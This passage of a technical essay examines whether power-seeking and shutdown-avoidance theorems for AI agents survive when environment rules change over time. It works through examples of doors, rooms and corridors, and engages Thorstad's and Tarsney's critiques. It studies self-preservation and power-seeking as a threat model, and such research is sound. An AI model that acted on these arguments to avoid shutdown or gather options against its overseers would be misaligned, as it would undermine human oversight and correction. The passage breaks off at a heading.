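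Letting γ approach 1 doesn't settle which choice is optimal. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) cites a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood which implies that, for a bounded sequence of rewards, the discounted average can converge only if the plain average does. In the doubling example, the discounted share of time in X keeps oscillating between about 0.497 and 0.503. When "off" is worth 5 and the other rewards are 10 and 0, this flips the optimal choice infinitely often. At nearly every γ close to 1, the six variants split three to three. Turner and colleagues define optimality at γ = 1 as a limit of this kind, which always exists when the transition rules are fixed but does not exist here.

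Bishop and colleagues also construct a sequence with larger swings, using blocks of length 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on (the factorials), so that each new block is eventually much longer than all the earlier ones combined. If the environment moves the agent between X and Y on that schedule, the share of time spent in X keeps swinging between values close to 0 and values close to 1. The lower limit of the average reward from living is then the worse of the two rewards, and the upper limit is the better. In every orbit, at least twice as many variants favour living as favour shutdown when living is judged by its upper limit, but at least twice as many favour shutdown as favour living when it is judged by its lower limit.

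The choice of limit also affects whether randomizing helps. Turner and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which can do as well as random ones when the rules are fixed. Wachs and colleagues note that random policies can do better than deterministic ones when the criterion is the upper limit of cost. For example, suppose a second building runs the doubling schedule with X and Y exchanged, and the agent must commit to one building at the start. With X worth 10 and Y worth 0, each building has a lower limit of 3.33. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected average of exactly 5 at every date, because one building is in X whenever the other is in Y. If "off" is worth 4, it is better than committing to either building but worse than the coin toss.

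### Time-stamped states never recur

Adding the date to the state makes these rules fixed but does not restore the limits. The state (off, 7) leads to (off, 8) and never to itself, so the new environment has no 1-cycles and no terminal states, even if the machine stays off permanently. The agent visits each pair (s, t) at most once, with a discounted weight of at most γ^t, and (1 − γ)γ^t goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Every entry of the limit is therefore 0, whereas the entries of a recurrent distribution add up to 1. Corollary 6.14 does not apply because it requires two 1-cycles.

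Bishop and colleagues use an environment of this form as a counterexample, a chain of states 0 → 1 → 2 → … with a single action and an arbitrary bounded sequence of costs. The only policy is stationary, yet its lower and upper averages can differ. In a finite MDP with fixed rules, the two averages are equal for every stationary policy. They can differ for a non-stationary policy, such as one that switches actions on a doubling schedule, but the best attainable value is the same under either average.

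A deadline makes the time-stamped model finite, but after the deadline every plan is in the same "end" state. There is then only one recurrent distribution, so there is nothing to compare using the corollary.

### Conditions that make the starting point irrelevant

Research on average reward under changing rules often avoids such trouble by assuming that the starting state gradually stops mattering. Wachs and colleagues measure this with a coefficient of ergodicity. For a transition matrix P whose row u lists the next-state probabilities from state u,

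ψ(P) = ½ · max over states u, v of Σ |P(u, k) − P(v, k)|, summed over k.

The coefficient ψ is 0 if all states have the same next-state probabilities and 1 if some two states share no possible next state. If ψ stays below some α < 1 for every policy and every period, the influence of the starting state shrinks at least as fast as α^h over h steps. Wachs and colleagues prove that an average-optimal plan then exists. Stettner derives optimality equations from a boundedness condition and the similar assumption that the product of such coefficients goes to 0. In *Optimal average value convergence in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes*, Park, Bean and Smith use a related requirement, the Doeblin condition, to prove that the best average over a finite horizon converges to the best average over an infinite one.

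Wachs and colleagues give the example of a machine that either works or has failed. The owner must replace a failed machine and may replace a working one, and whatever the owner does, the machine works in the next period with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Under any one plan, the machine's initial condition changes its probability of working ten periods later by at most 1/59,049.

Permanent shutdown violates the conditions that Stettner and Wachs et al. use. An agent in "off" and an agent that can remain in a live room have no next state in common, so the coefficient is 1 in every period. Where the conditions hold, an agent that switches off today has the same long-run prospects as one that stays on, so it has no reason to avoid shutdown. Cao's chapter comes closer to covering this case, since permanent shutdown creates a separate long-run class, but its results concern the best policy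 for one given reward function.

Jali and colleagues avoid the distant future differently, by comparing an agent's reward with the best average it could get if the current rules stayed in force forever. In the doubling example, the benchmark for staying on is X's reward during an X block and Y's during a Y block. "Off" is then compared with only one alternative at a time, and it has the higher reward in three of the six variants.

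### Rooms that stay open

One guarantee about shutdown needs neither convergence nor ergodicity. Suppose that "off" is permanent and that there are n rooms, each of which the agent can reach with certainty and then occupy at every later date. The agent knows the schedule, and all the other rules may keep changing forever. Then in every orbit:

*At least n times as many variants favour staying out of "off" as favour ending up there, by the lower or the upper limit.*

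"Off" is worth exactly R(off) under either limit. The alternatives are worth at least as much as the best of the n rooms, since the agent can settle in any of them. If a variant favours "off", then R(off) is higher than the reward of every room. Swapping the rewards of "off" and one room gives a variant in which the agent can earn more by settling in that room than by staying in "off". Each of the n swaps puts the highest of these n + 1 rewards in a different room, so each produces a different variant.

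In the small environment with fixed rules, the agent can settle in L1, R1 or R2, so n is 3. This matches the three-quarters figure that Turner and Tadepalli proved for that case. In the doubling example, the agent cannot stay in X or Y, so n is 0 and there is no guarantee.

The rooms have to stay open forever, with zero probability of sending their occupant to "off", which is a strong assumption about any physical place. Even a one-in-a-billion probability at each step gives a room the same long-run average as "off".

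## Whether the number of reachable options still measures power

The guarantee about rooms that stay open is a count: the more such rooms there are, the larger the share of goals that favour staying out of "off". People often explain the power-seeking theorems in the same way, by saying that an agent has more power where it can reach more places. If places can open and close, there are at least three numbers to count, and none of them reliably tracks POWER. (Calculations without a named source are new here and follow from the published definitions.)

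### Three ways to count

The easiest way to count reachable options is to assume that today's rules will last. In *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) call the fixed MDP built from the rules at a single time a *snapshot*. The snapshot count at a state is the number of states the agent could reach from it if the snapshot never changed.

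The scheduled count uses the rules that will be in force at each time step. Graph theorists study this problem with temporal graphs, which are networks whose links exist only at certain time steps. *Recognizing and Realizing Temporal Reachability Graphs* (2025) defines a strict temporal path as a path whose links come at strictly increasing times. Suppose a ferry runs between islands B and C only on Monday, and another runs between A and B only on Tuesday. A traveller who starts on C can reach both other islands, but one who starts on A can reach only B, because the Monday ferry has already gone. Monday's snapshot shows A cut off, while a route map without dates shows every island connected to every other.

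When transitions change over time, A can reach B and B can reach C even though A cannot reach C. *Simple, Strict, Proper, and Directed* (2025) treats this as a fundamental difference from fixed graphs, where reachability always carries over. In a fixed MDP, moving to a new state never increases the number of states an agent can reach, since it could already reach them all through that state. When the transition function changes, the number of reachable states depends on the time as well as the current state. *Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021) warns that a connection available to someone setting out now may not exist for someone setting out later.

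If the sequence of rules is random, the expected count is the average of the scheduled count over the possible sequences. In the yard example, an agent in the yard at time 1 has a snapshot count of 1, because it can only stay where it is. Its scheduled count is 3, because the gates to the shed and the tower will open at time 3. If the gates had a 50% chance of ever opening, the expected count would be 2.

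### POWER at a state and a time

POWER needs a date as well. Let V_R(s, t, γ) be the highest expected discounted reward available to an agent in state s at time t, under the rules T_t, T_{t+1} and so on. Then

POWER_D(s, t, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s, t, γ) − R(s)].

Discounting starts at t, and the expectation is over reward functions drawn from D. If the sequence of rules is random, V_R also averages over sequences, and at each step the agent's plan can depend only on what it has observed so far.

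The 2021 comparison of states carries over to this definition. Let F_t(s) be the set of visit distributions available from s at time t. Suppose that, for every γ, F_t(s) contains a copy of F_u(s') by the same relabelling, which sends s' to s. Then

POWER_D(s, t, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s', u, γ).

The chain of inequalities that proves Proposition 6.6 uses only the two sets of vectors, so the proof holds even when they start at different times. The result can also compare a state with itself at two different times. Every plan open to an agent in the yard at time 1, such as waiting two steps and then entering the shed, is also open at time 3. The yard therefore has at least as much POWER at time 3 as at time 1 for every distribution of goals.

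The table gives the figures for independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1.

| Time in the yard | Snapshot count | Scheduled count | POWER in the snapshot | Actual POWER, γ = 0.9 | Actual POWER, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The snapshot count excludes the gates until they open. The scheduled count includes them from the start but doesn't account for the delay before they open, which matters a good deal at γ = 0.5.

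The table also shows an agent gaining POWER by standing still, which can't happen under fixed rules. A rise in POWER over time is therefore poor evidence that the agent sought it. To judge whether an action seeks POWER, we have to compare it with the other actions available at the same moment, using the POWER of the states they lead to at the next step.

### Two doors that may close

When rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], POWER increases with the number of options. The best of n rewards is below x with probability xⁿ, so its average is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

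Suppose an agent in a lobby has to choose between an east room with three doors and a west room with two. Each door leads to a different place, where the agent then stays forever. After entering a room, the agent sees which doors are open and must leave through one of them at the next step. The west doors are always open. Two particular doors in the east room both close for good before the agent arrives with probability p, which the agent knows.

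Today's count favours the east room by three to two, whatever p is. But the agent will find three options there with probability 1 − p and only one with probability p, so the east room's expected POWER on arrival is

(1 − p) × 3/4 + p × 1/2 = 3/4 − p/4.

The west room's POWER is 2/3. The east room falls behind once p exceeds 1/3.

The expected count is an improvement, but using it to compare the rooms still gives the wrong answer for some values of p. The east room has 3 − 2p doors on average, which is more than two when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.4 it averages 2.2 doors, but its POWER is only 0.65, while the room with two certain doors has a POWER of 0.667. At p = 1/2 both rooms average two doors, but the east room has an even chance of one or three, so its POWER is lower, at (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 0.625.

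The reason is diminishing returns. Going from one option to two adds 1/6 to POWER, but going from two to three adds only 1/12, so the possible loss outweighs the equally likely gain. This holds whenever rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, because a further draw is less and less likely to beat the best so far. (If the rewards never vary, extra options add nothing at all.)

The threshold of 1/3 depends on the distribution. If a place is worth 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, a third door adds almost as much as the second, and the threshold rises to about 0.4975. If a place is worth 1 with probability 0.99, one door is nearly always enough, and the threshold falls to about 0.01, although very little POWER is at stake.

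POWER also depends on whether the doors close together. If each of the two closes independently with probability p, the expected count is still 3 − 2p, but the agent is less likely to lose both. With uniform rewards, the threshold for POWER rises from 1/3 to √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A drift that removes many options at once, such as a power cut, therefore reduces POWER more than one that removes the same expected number independently.

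### More POWER, but less often the best choice

Even when POWER is calculated correctly, it doesn't determine which room agents will choose. Turner and colleagues showed this for fixed environments with a detour example, in which the high-POWER state gives access to three final places but two of them are closer by another route. They explain that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal value, while the probability of being optimal is more like a median.

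In the lobby, with permanent doors, the two measures agree. The east room has more POWER, and it contains the best of the five places with probability 3/5. A chance of closure can separate them. For an agent with γ close to 1, whose single step in either room hardly counts, the probability that going east is optimal is

3/5 − 2p/5 + 2p²/15.

This falls below 1/2 at p ≈ 0.275, before the east room loses its lead in POWER.

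| p | Expected doors, east | POWER, east (west is 0.667) | Chance that east is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.675 | 0.492 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.650 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.433 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

At p = 0.3, most randomly drawn goals favour the west room, even though the east room has more POWER and more doors on average. The east room has more POWER because its advantage under the goals that favour it is larger, on average, than its disadvantage under the others. The two rooms lead to separate places and take equally long to reach, so neither choice involves a detour.

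The gap comes from uncertain options. Drift makes otherwise permanent options uncertain, but a fixed rule that opened and closed doors at random would produce the same gap.

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, no "most" inequality holds in either direction if we count only the variants that permute rewards among the five final places. If one place is worth 1 and the others 0, three of the five variants favour the east room for any p below 1. But if one place is worth 0 and the others 1, only one variant has a strict preference, and it favours the west room for any p above 0.

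### An agent with an out-of-date map

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best plan, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give odd results. Some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but a ticket buyer doesn't have the power to win it in the ordinary sense. Another appendix therefore defines a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows, and averages the result over goals.

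That version matters more when the rules change, because a policy can become out of date even if the agent forgets nothing. Lecarpentier and Rachelson study agents that receive the current snapshot of the environment but don't know how it will change, and note that the values these agents calculate differ from the true values.

Suppose the two east doors are certain to close, but the agent in the lobby doesn't know it. It expects to reach the best of five places, worth 5/6 on average. An informed agent would know that only three places will be available and would get 3/4 on average. The uninformed agent goes to whichever room seems to contain the best place, and if the door it wanted has closed, it takes the one that remains. It gets 2/3 on average, no more than if it always went west.

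The loss grows with the number of options that exist only in the agent's model. If the east room has more doors that will close before the agent can use them, the agent expects more reward from going east, goes there more often, and gets less.

### Dreamland and the reward for extra states

Even under fixed rules, the number of reachable options can be higher where the agent has less power. Thorstad's Dreamland, for example, is a network of harmless states that the agent can't leave. If the agent can stay in any of Dreamland's n states or move to any other in one step, Dreamland has POWER n/(n + 1) with uniform rewards. With three states, its POWER is 3/4, which is more than the 2/3 of R1 in the right room.

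Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remedy. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike, they give up the counting argument, because the fact that shutdown is one state is then weak evidence about whether an agent will avoid it.

One possible reply is Turner's answer to Ofer, also given in *MDPs are not subjective*, that the agent's encoding fixes the states, so modellers can't add more at will. This rules out states that exist only in the modeller's description, but not Dreamland's extra states, which its designers actually build and the agent can tell apart.

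A better reply is that states should count as different options only if the reward function can distinguish them. If designers reward agents for measurable features, and every dream state has the same features, then all n states share one reward and Dreamland's POWER is 1/2, the same as that of "off". Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* works this way, since its rewards depend only on the items the agent holds. The drawback is that two rooms with the same features also count as one, so the count is only as good as the list of features.

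Uneven detail is a remaining problem. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post by Turner, argues that the strength of instrumental convergence depends on the ratio of options for living to options for dying, so splitting every option in two doesn't change it. A commenter objected that this assumes equal detail everywhere, and that a model with fine detail in one region and almost none in another would exaggerate the importance of the first. Turner agreed, and described the post as only the start of a theory.

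Drift makes this problem worse. An agent usually knows today's rules in more detail than next year's, so its model might list forty options before a change and only one entry for everything after it. Counting options in that model favours actions that exploit the current rules, but the difference in counts may reflect only the agent's ignorance of the later ones.

The effect of change on Dreamland's lead depends on whether Dreamland or the rooms change. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, but with probability 0.7 it collapses to one state before the agent arrives. Its expected number of states is 30.7, compared with two for R1, yet its expected POWER is about 0.647, below R1's 0.667. Once the chance of collapse exceeds 2/3, no number of dream states can restore its lead. If Dreamland is stable and the rooms may close, its lead grows. A simulation running on a sealed computer could well be less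 exposed to change than a position in the outside world. If so, drift would strengthen Thorstad's objection.

### Permuted goals and actual agents

The other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Thorstad illustrates this with the small environment of two rooms and an "off" state, this time including a start and two doorways. The agent values "off" at 3 and the other seven states at 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it shuts itself down.

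These eight numbers have 1,680 distinct arrangements. If the agent maximises average reward, shutdown is the single best outcome in 321 of them, or about 19%. According to Thorstad, the argument is most naturally read as a claim that this agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements.

Thorstad doubts that permuted values arise so easily. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not close to having the two numbers reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions creates many more permutations in which a crime ranks first, but does little to make a person with such values more likely. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the argument, argues that theorems that assume nothing about how designers choose rewards show at most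 that designers should use some judgement.

Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but suggest that it may be hard to find the variants that don't encourage power-seeking. Thorstad responds that this difficulty needs its own argument, and that the permutation count doesn't provide one. Turner conceded more in a note added to *The More Power At Stake* in 2023. He calls the post technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions are not the goals of trained systems and real policies are not optimal. He recommends the later work on retargetable decision-makers as more realistic.

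The number of reachable options can still serve as a default measure of power for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals, but it is a weak basis for predicting the behavior of an agent whose designers chose its rewards carefully.

Thorstad also objects that even if one accepts the theorems, they don't establish what the larger argument about AI risk requires. They concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument depends on agents permanently disempowering humanity. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals could be benign, such as saving whales.

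Drift doesn't affect this last objection and barely affects the one about permutations, since neither depends on the transition function. Drift can change the count without changing the agent. If builders permanently brick up the right room before the agent sets out, shutdown becomes the single best outcome in 580 of the 1,680 arrangements, up from 321. Thorstad's agent shuts itself down in both cases because it values "off" more than any other state.

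## When the future dynamics are uncertain and the goal is fixed

Thorstad's agent shuts itself down because it is sure of two things: what it values and what "off" will be like. The power-seeking theorems vary the first and hold the second fixed. Changing dynamics make the opposite possible. An agent with one unchanging goal may not know where its actions will lead next year, and this could give it a reason to keep its options open. (Calculations without a named source are again new here.)

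A commenter on Turner's 2020 post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* hypothesized that uncertainty about future dynamics makes powerful states instrumentally convergent even for an agent with a single goal. The commenter compared this to the way money helps people deal with unforeseen circumstances.

Turner and colleagues quote Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, which refers to "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The theorems deal with the range of goals, while the commenter's suggestion deals with the range of situations.

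### Moving the outcomes instead of the goal

Mathematically, the two kinds of variation are closely linked. Write φx for the lottery x with its outcomes relabelled, and φu for the utilities relabelled in the same way. As in the proof by Turner and Tadepalli, relabelling both changes nothing: x · u = (φx) · (φu). Replacing u with φ⁻¹u, where φ⁻¹ undoes φ, gives

(φx) · u = x · (φ⁻¹u).

Changing the outcomes while keeping the goal fixed (the left-hand side) gives the same expected utility as changing the goal while keeping the outcomes fixed (the right-hand side).

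For example, suppose an agent must enter one of two corridors and cannot come back. The left corridor has one room and the right corridor has two. The three rooms contain a piano, a telescope and an empty crate, which the agent values at 10, 5 and 0. Once the agent is in a corridor, movers shuffle the three objects among the rooms, and all six arrangements are equally likely. The agent then sees where everything is and picks a room in its corridor.

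| Object in the left room | Value of the left corridor | Value of the right corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Piano | 10 | 5 |
| Telescope | 5 | 10 |
| Crate | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 8.33 |

Each of the first three rows covers two arrangements. These six arrangements match the Pac-Man table, with the left room in place of the ghost and the two right-hand rooms in place of the fruit. In the Pac-Man table each row was a different goal, and four of the six goals favoured going right. Here the rows are possible futures for one agent, which must choose a corridor before it knows which future it will get. It goes right because the average value is higher there. The same is true for any three values that aren't all equal, because the better of two random objects is worth more on average than one random object.

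The general result needs only the copy condition. Let V(X) be the expected value of having the option set X when a uniformly random relabelling σ is about to act on all the outcomes and the agent can choose after seeing it:

V(X) = average over all σ of the maximum of (σx) · u for x in X.

If some relabelling φ maps the set A into the set B, then

V(B) ≥ average over all σ of the maximum of (σφx) · u for x in A = V(A).

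The inequality holds because B contains φx for every x in A. The equality holds because σφ ranges over all the relabellings as σ does. So B has at least as high an expected value as A under *every* goal.

This is stronger than a "most" inequality, which allows up to half of an orbit to favour A. Unlike the 2022 theorem, it doesn't require φ to consist of swaps, and it holds whatever the agent's other options are. But it does require the agent to choose well after the change. An agent that expected to pick a room at random would average 5 in either corridor.

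By the identity above, V(X) also equals the best attainable value averaged over the orbit of u. The average over goals that defines POWER is here an average over possible futures, so a single agent has a reason to care about it.

Economists have studied a similar problem in which people know their options but not their future tastes. In a model Kreps proposed in 1979, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. *Closure operators* (2022) illustrates the model with Alice, who can predict her choice perfectly and cares only about the best item on the menu, and Bob, who may end up ranking the items differently and so values extra ones. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, starts from the same idea that a person unsure of her future taste weakly prefers menus with additional alternatives. Like Alice, the agent in the corridors is sure of its taste,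 but it values extra rooms as Bob would, because it doesn't know what will be in them.

### When the shuffle may not happen

Now suppose the movers come only with probability q, and the piano starts in the left room. The left corridor is worth

10(1 − q) + 5q = 10 − 5q,

and the right corridor is worth

5(1 − q) + 8.33q = 5 + 3.33q.

The two are equal at q = 0.6. Below that, the agent goes left to get the piano, its favourite object, and above it, the agent goes right to have a choice of two rooms. An agent whose favourite object starts on the right goes right at every q. So four of the six ways to assign the values favour the right corridor when q is below 0.6, and all six do when q is above 0.6.

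The threshold depends on how much the agent prefers its favourite object to the next best one. With values of 10, 9 and 0 it is about 0.23, and with 10, 1 and 0 it is about 0.73. It is never higher than 3/4, which is the threshold for an agent that wants the piano and is indifferent between the other two objects. Such an agent favours the right corridor when the piano is more likely than not to end up there. The probability of this is 2q/3, which is more than 1/2 when q is above 3/4. With n rooms on the right, the highest threshold for any goal is (n + 1)/(2n). This is always above 1/2, so if the shuffle has a probability of 1/2 or less, some goals favour the single room however many rooms are on the right.

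Delaying the shuffle affects the agent's choice in much the same way as making it uncertain. Suppose the agent collects the value of its object at every step and can change rooms within its corridor, and the first shuffle is certain to happen at step k. The steps from k onwards account for a fraction γ^k of the total discount weight, so γ^k takes the place of q. The agent goes right if the shuffle happens within 4 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 50 steps at γ = 0.99.

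If the movers instead come with probability h before each later step, the agent goes right when h is above 1/6 at γ = 0.9, or above 1/66 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, any positive h is eventually enough. A higher γ had the opposite effect in the earlier example of a room that leaked into "off", because the leak destroyed the agent's options, while the movers only rearrange them.

### Which changes give every goal the same preference

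The result assumes that the change treats outcomes alike. Suppose the telescope starts on the left, with the piano and the crate on the right. The right corridor is damp, so the movers, if they come, always exchange the piano and the telescope. The left corridor is then worth 5 + 5q and the right corridor 10 − 5q. The agent goes left when q is above 1/2, even though the right corridor has more rooms, all of them stay open, and the agent sees the new arrangement before choosing a room. If the movers are certain to come, the agent knows the piano will be on the left, and the conclusion is again a count over goals, with four of the six favouring going right.

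The proof still works without a uniform shuffle, as long as there is some φ that maps A into B for which the relabellings σ and σφ are always equally likely. In the corridors, this means that swapping the final contents of the left room and one particular room on the right never changes an arrangement's probability. The condition holds, for example, if a fair coin toss decides whether the piano and the telescope trade places. If the piano starts on the left and the telescope on the right, each corridor is then worth 7.5.

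Even this weaker symmetry is a strong assumption about real changes, and permanent shutdown violates it. If "off" is the single option and always stays off, no change can turn it into one of the rooms. An agent that values "off" at 10 and two rooms at 5 and 0 gets 10 by shutting down and 5 by staying on, however often the rooms swap, so Thorstad's agent still shuts itself down.

The agent also has to see the change before its final choice. If it must pick a room before the movers come, the right corridor is worth 5 at every q, and the left corridor is worth 10 − 5q, which is never less than 5. If the agent sees the new arrangement in time with probability s, the right corridor is worth 5 + 3.33qs. The threshold for q is then 0.6 at s = 1, 0.75 at s = 1/2, and 1 at s = 0.

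This agrees with an older finding in economics. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) relates the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) considers a choice that fixes everything the agent does later, as entering the left corridor does. An agent that avoids such a choice when it expects little information also avoids it when it expects more, because information is useful only to an agent that can still act on it.

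When the first choice limits later ones only partly, the effect is less reliable. In one of Epstein's models, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not back, and the planner paves less land if more information is coming. But in Epstein's model of a person dividing money between spending and saving, the prospect of earlier information can raise or lower spending, even though money spent now is unavailable later.

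Finally, the options have to remain available. If the movers lock one of the two right-hand rooms at random after the shuffle, the right corridor is again worth 5 at every q, and the second room no longer gives the agent a reason to go right.

### Changes the agent did not foresee

The commenter's analogy with money was about unforeseen circumstances, but the agent in the corridors knows that movers may come. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) distinguishes the two cases. It uses "Small World" for uncertainty about questions the agent has already posed, and "Large World" for possibilities the agent has not thought of. In its example, a plan to ferry missionaries across a river might allow for a broken oar and a thunderstorm, but still fail because the boat springs a leak that the planner hadn't considered.

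Under Small World uncertainty, the agent needs no separate preference for flexibility. Chávez and Shachter define an action's brittleness as how far it is expected to fall short of the action that turns out to be best. They prove that the least brittle action has the highest expected utility. In the corridor example, the piano is always in one of the rooms, so the best choice in hindsight is always worth 10. The brittleness of going left is 5q and that of going right is 5 − 3.33q, which are equal at q = 0.6, as before.

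The same paper has a second measure for agents that may revise their probabilities. It averages the shortfall over all values of q from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The average is about 0.67 for the left corridor and 1.5 for the right. By this measure the left corridor, which has one room, is more flexible, even for an agent that puts q at 0.7 and should therefore go right.

If the change is a Large World one, the agent's model contains no movers, so the agent acts as if q were 0 and goes left. If movers then turn up, it gets 5 on average when it could have had 8.33. Extra options would have helped, as the analogy with money suggests, but the agent had no reason in its model to seek them. The agent could set aside some probability for changes it can't describe and assume that they treat all outcomes alike. That is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but it assumes the symmetry that the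 result depends on.

The single-goal result avoids Thorstad's objection that agents act on their own values and not on permutations of them, because the permutations are now futures that the agent itself considers possible. But a similar doubt arises about how probable those futures are. Being able to conceive of many rearrangements of the world doesn't make any of them likely. In one, for example, robbing an old woman has the effects that helping her has today, and a sensible agent would give that future almost no weight.

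The result also leaves out the downsides of getting the larger option set. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of a person's goals, but the person would not necessarily rob a bank to get it, because people also value fairness and the welfare of others. The agent in the corridors would give up at most 3.33 to enter the right corridor instead of the left, and only if the shuffle is certain. If going right also caused a harm that the agent valued at −100, it would go left at every q.

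Taking power from people may not give an agent more options. Thorstad cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that it may remove some, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

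## Accounts of power that do not assume a transition function

The two corridors differed only in the lotteries they offered the agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, builds a general account of power on such sets of lotteries. It uses no transition function and no reward collected step by step. Other researchers have described power in terms of resources, later choices, or the information that flows from an agent's actions to its observations. Most of these accounts allow the rules to change, but they differ in how much they establish about what agents will do. (Calculations without a named source are again worked out here.)

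### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney's agent moves through a finite decision tree. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, each branch at a chance node has a given probability, and every path ends in an outcome from a set of at least three. A strategy assigns an action, possibly a random one, to each choice node, and so produces a lottery over final outcomes. L(t) is the set of lotteries available at the start of a tree t. Between two subtrees, an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the one whose best lottery has the higher expected utility.

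Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The distribution must stay the same when utilities are permuted among the outcomes, and it must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. Functions that value all outcomes equally have probability zero. The agent breaks ties at random.

Suppose some relation ranks tree t above tree t'. It can represent a convergent instrumental goal in three strengths:

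- *weak*, if the random agent is at least as likely to choose t as t';
- *strict*, if it is more likely to choose t;
- *absolute*, if it chooses t with probability 1.

Tarsney tests four conditions for saying that t gives more power than t'. Each condition has to hold under every distribution of the kind just described.

| Relation between the two sets | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|
| L(t) contains L(t') and more | strict |
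| L(t) contains L(t') in its interior | absolute |
| L(t) contains a relabelled L(t') and more | weak |
| L(t) contains a relabelled L(t') in its interior | strict |

A lottery is in the interior of L(t) if an agent at t can also get every lottery close to it. The second row follows because moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one in the best lottery at t' gives a lottery that is still available at t. So t is better for every agent that isn't indifferent to everything.

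The third row is close to the copy condition of Turner and colleagues, except that the relabelling need not consist of swaps. It gives only weak convergence because the additional lotteries may leave both options equally likely to be chosen. For example, suppose t' offers the single lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and t offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery at t' into one of those at t. But an agent picks t' whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, and t whenever it prefers the second to the first, so it is equally likely to pick either.

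### Where changing rules enter the decision tree

None of these proofs needs two nodes to follow the same rule. A door that leads to a corridor on Monday and to a brick wall on Tuesday simply appears as two nodes with different branches. The proofs do need L(t) to be closed and convex, which follows from the finite tree and the agent's ability to randomise. The remaining steps use the geometry of these sets and the symmetry of the distribution over goals. (One example in the appendix treats a point on a line segment as an interior point, although with four outcomes the segment has no interior. A small solid set of lotteries works in its place, so the proposition stands.)

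The finite tree imposes a deadline and requires a probability for every chance event. It can represent hidden changes if it branches on what the agent observes and its probabilities are the agent's beliefs, but it has no branch for a change that the agent has never considered.

Changing rules matter more when Tarsney applies the results, for example to survival. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and Tarsney suggests that a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as much power. On the moving floor described earlier, though, a living agent that does nothing still ends up in another room. If an operator restarts machines that are off, shutdown also leads to further choice nodes and may offer the larger set of lotteries.

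The argument also applies to information, including information about the changes themselves. Information that comes without a penalty never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. In the example of the garden and the cellar, an agent that doesn't see the coin toss has only one lottery, with even odds of each room. An agent that sees the toss can choose either room for certain, or any mixture of the two. A random agent is therefore more likely than not to look, provided that there is no penalty for looking.

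### Pairs that no notion of power can rank

All four relations leave many pairs of trees unranked, and Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no better definition could fill every gap. The proof uses two trees. With three outcomes, they work as follows:

- In the *elimination* tree, the agent removes one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2.
- In the *boosting* tree, the agent picks one outcome to have probability 3/5, and the other two have probability 1/5 each.

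If two outcomes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, elimination gives 1 and boosting gives 4/5. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, elimination gives 1/2 and boosting gives 3/5. So a distribution concentrated on goals of the first kind makes the agent almost certain to eliminate, and one concentrated on the second kind makes it almost certain to boost. Both distributions can meet all of Tarsney's conditions, so any ranking of the two trees is wrong for one of the distributions.

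More information about the goals can determine whether elimination or boosting is better. If the utilities are scaled so that the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one x, then elimination is worth (1 + x)/2 and boosting is worth (3 + x)/5. Elimination is therefore better when x is above 1/3, which has probability 2/3 if the utilities are independent and uniform. Tarsney explains the disagreement by contrasting agents that are easy to please, which want protection from a few bad outcomes, with agents that are hard to please, which want a better chance of a few good ones.

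Changing rules can easily create such pairs, as in the lobby with the closing doors. When the chance of closure is strictly between 0 and 1, different orbits favour different rooms, so no relation of Tarsney's kind can rank the two.

### Control that has to last

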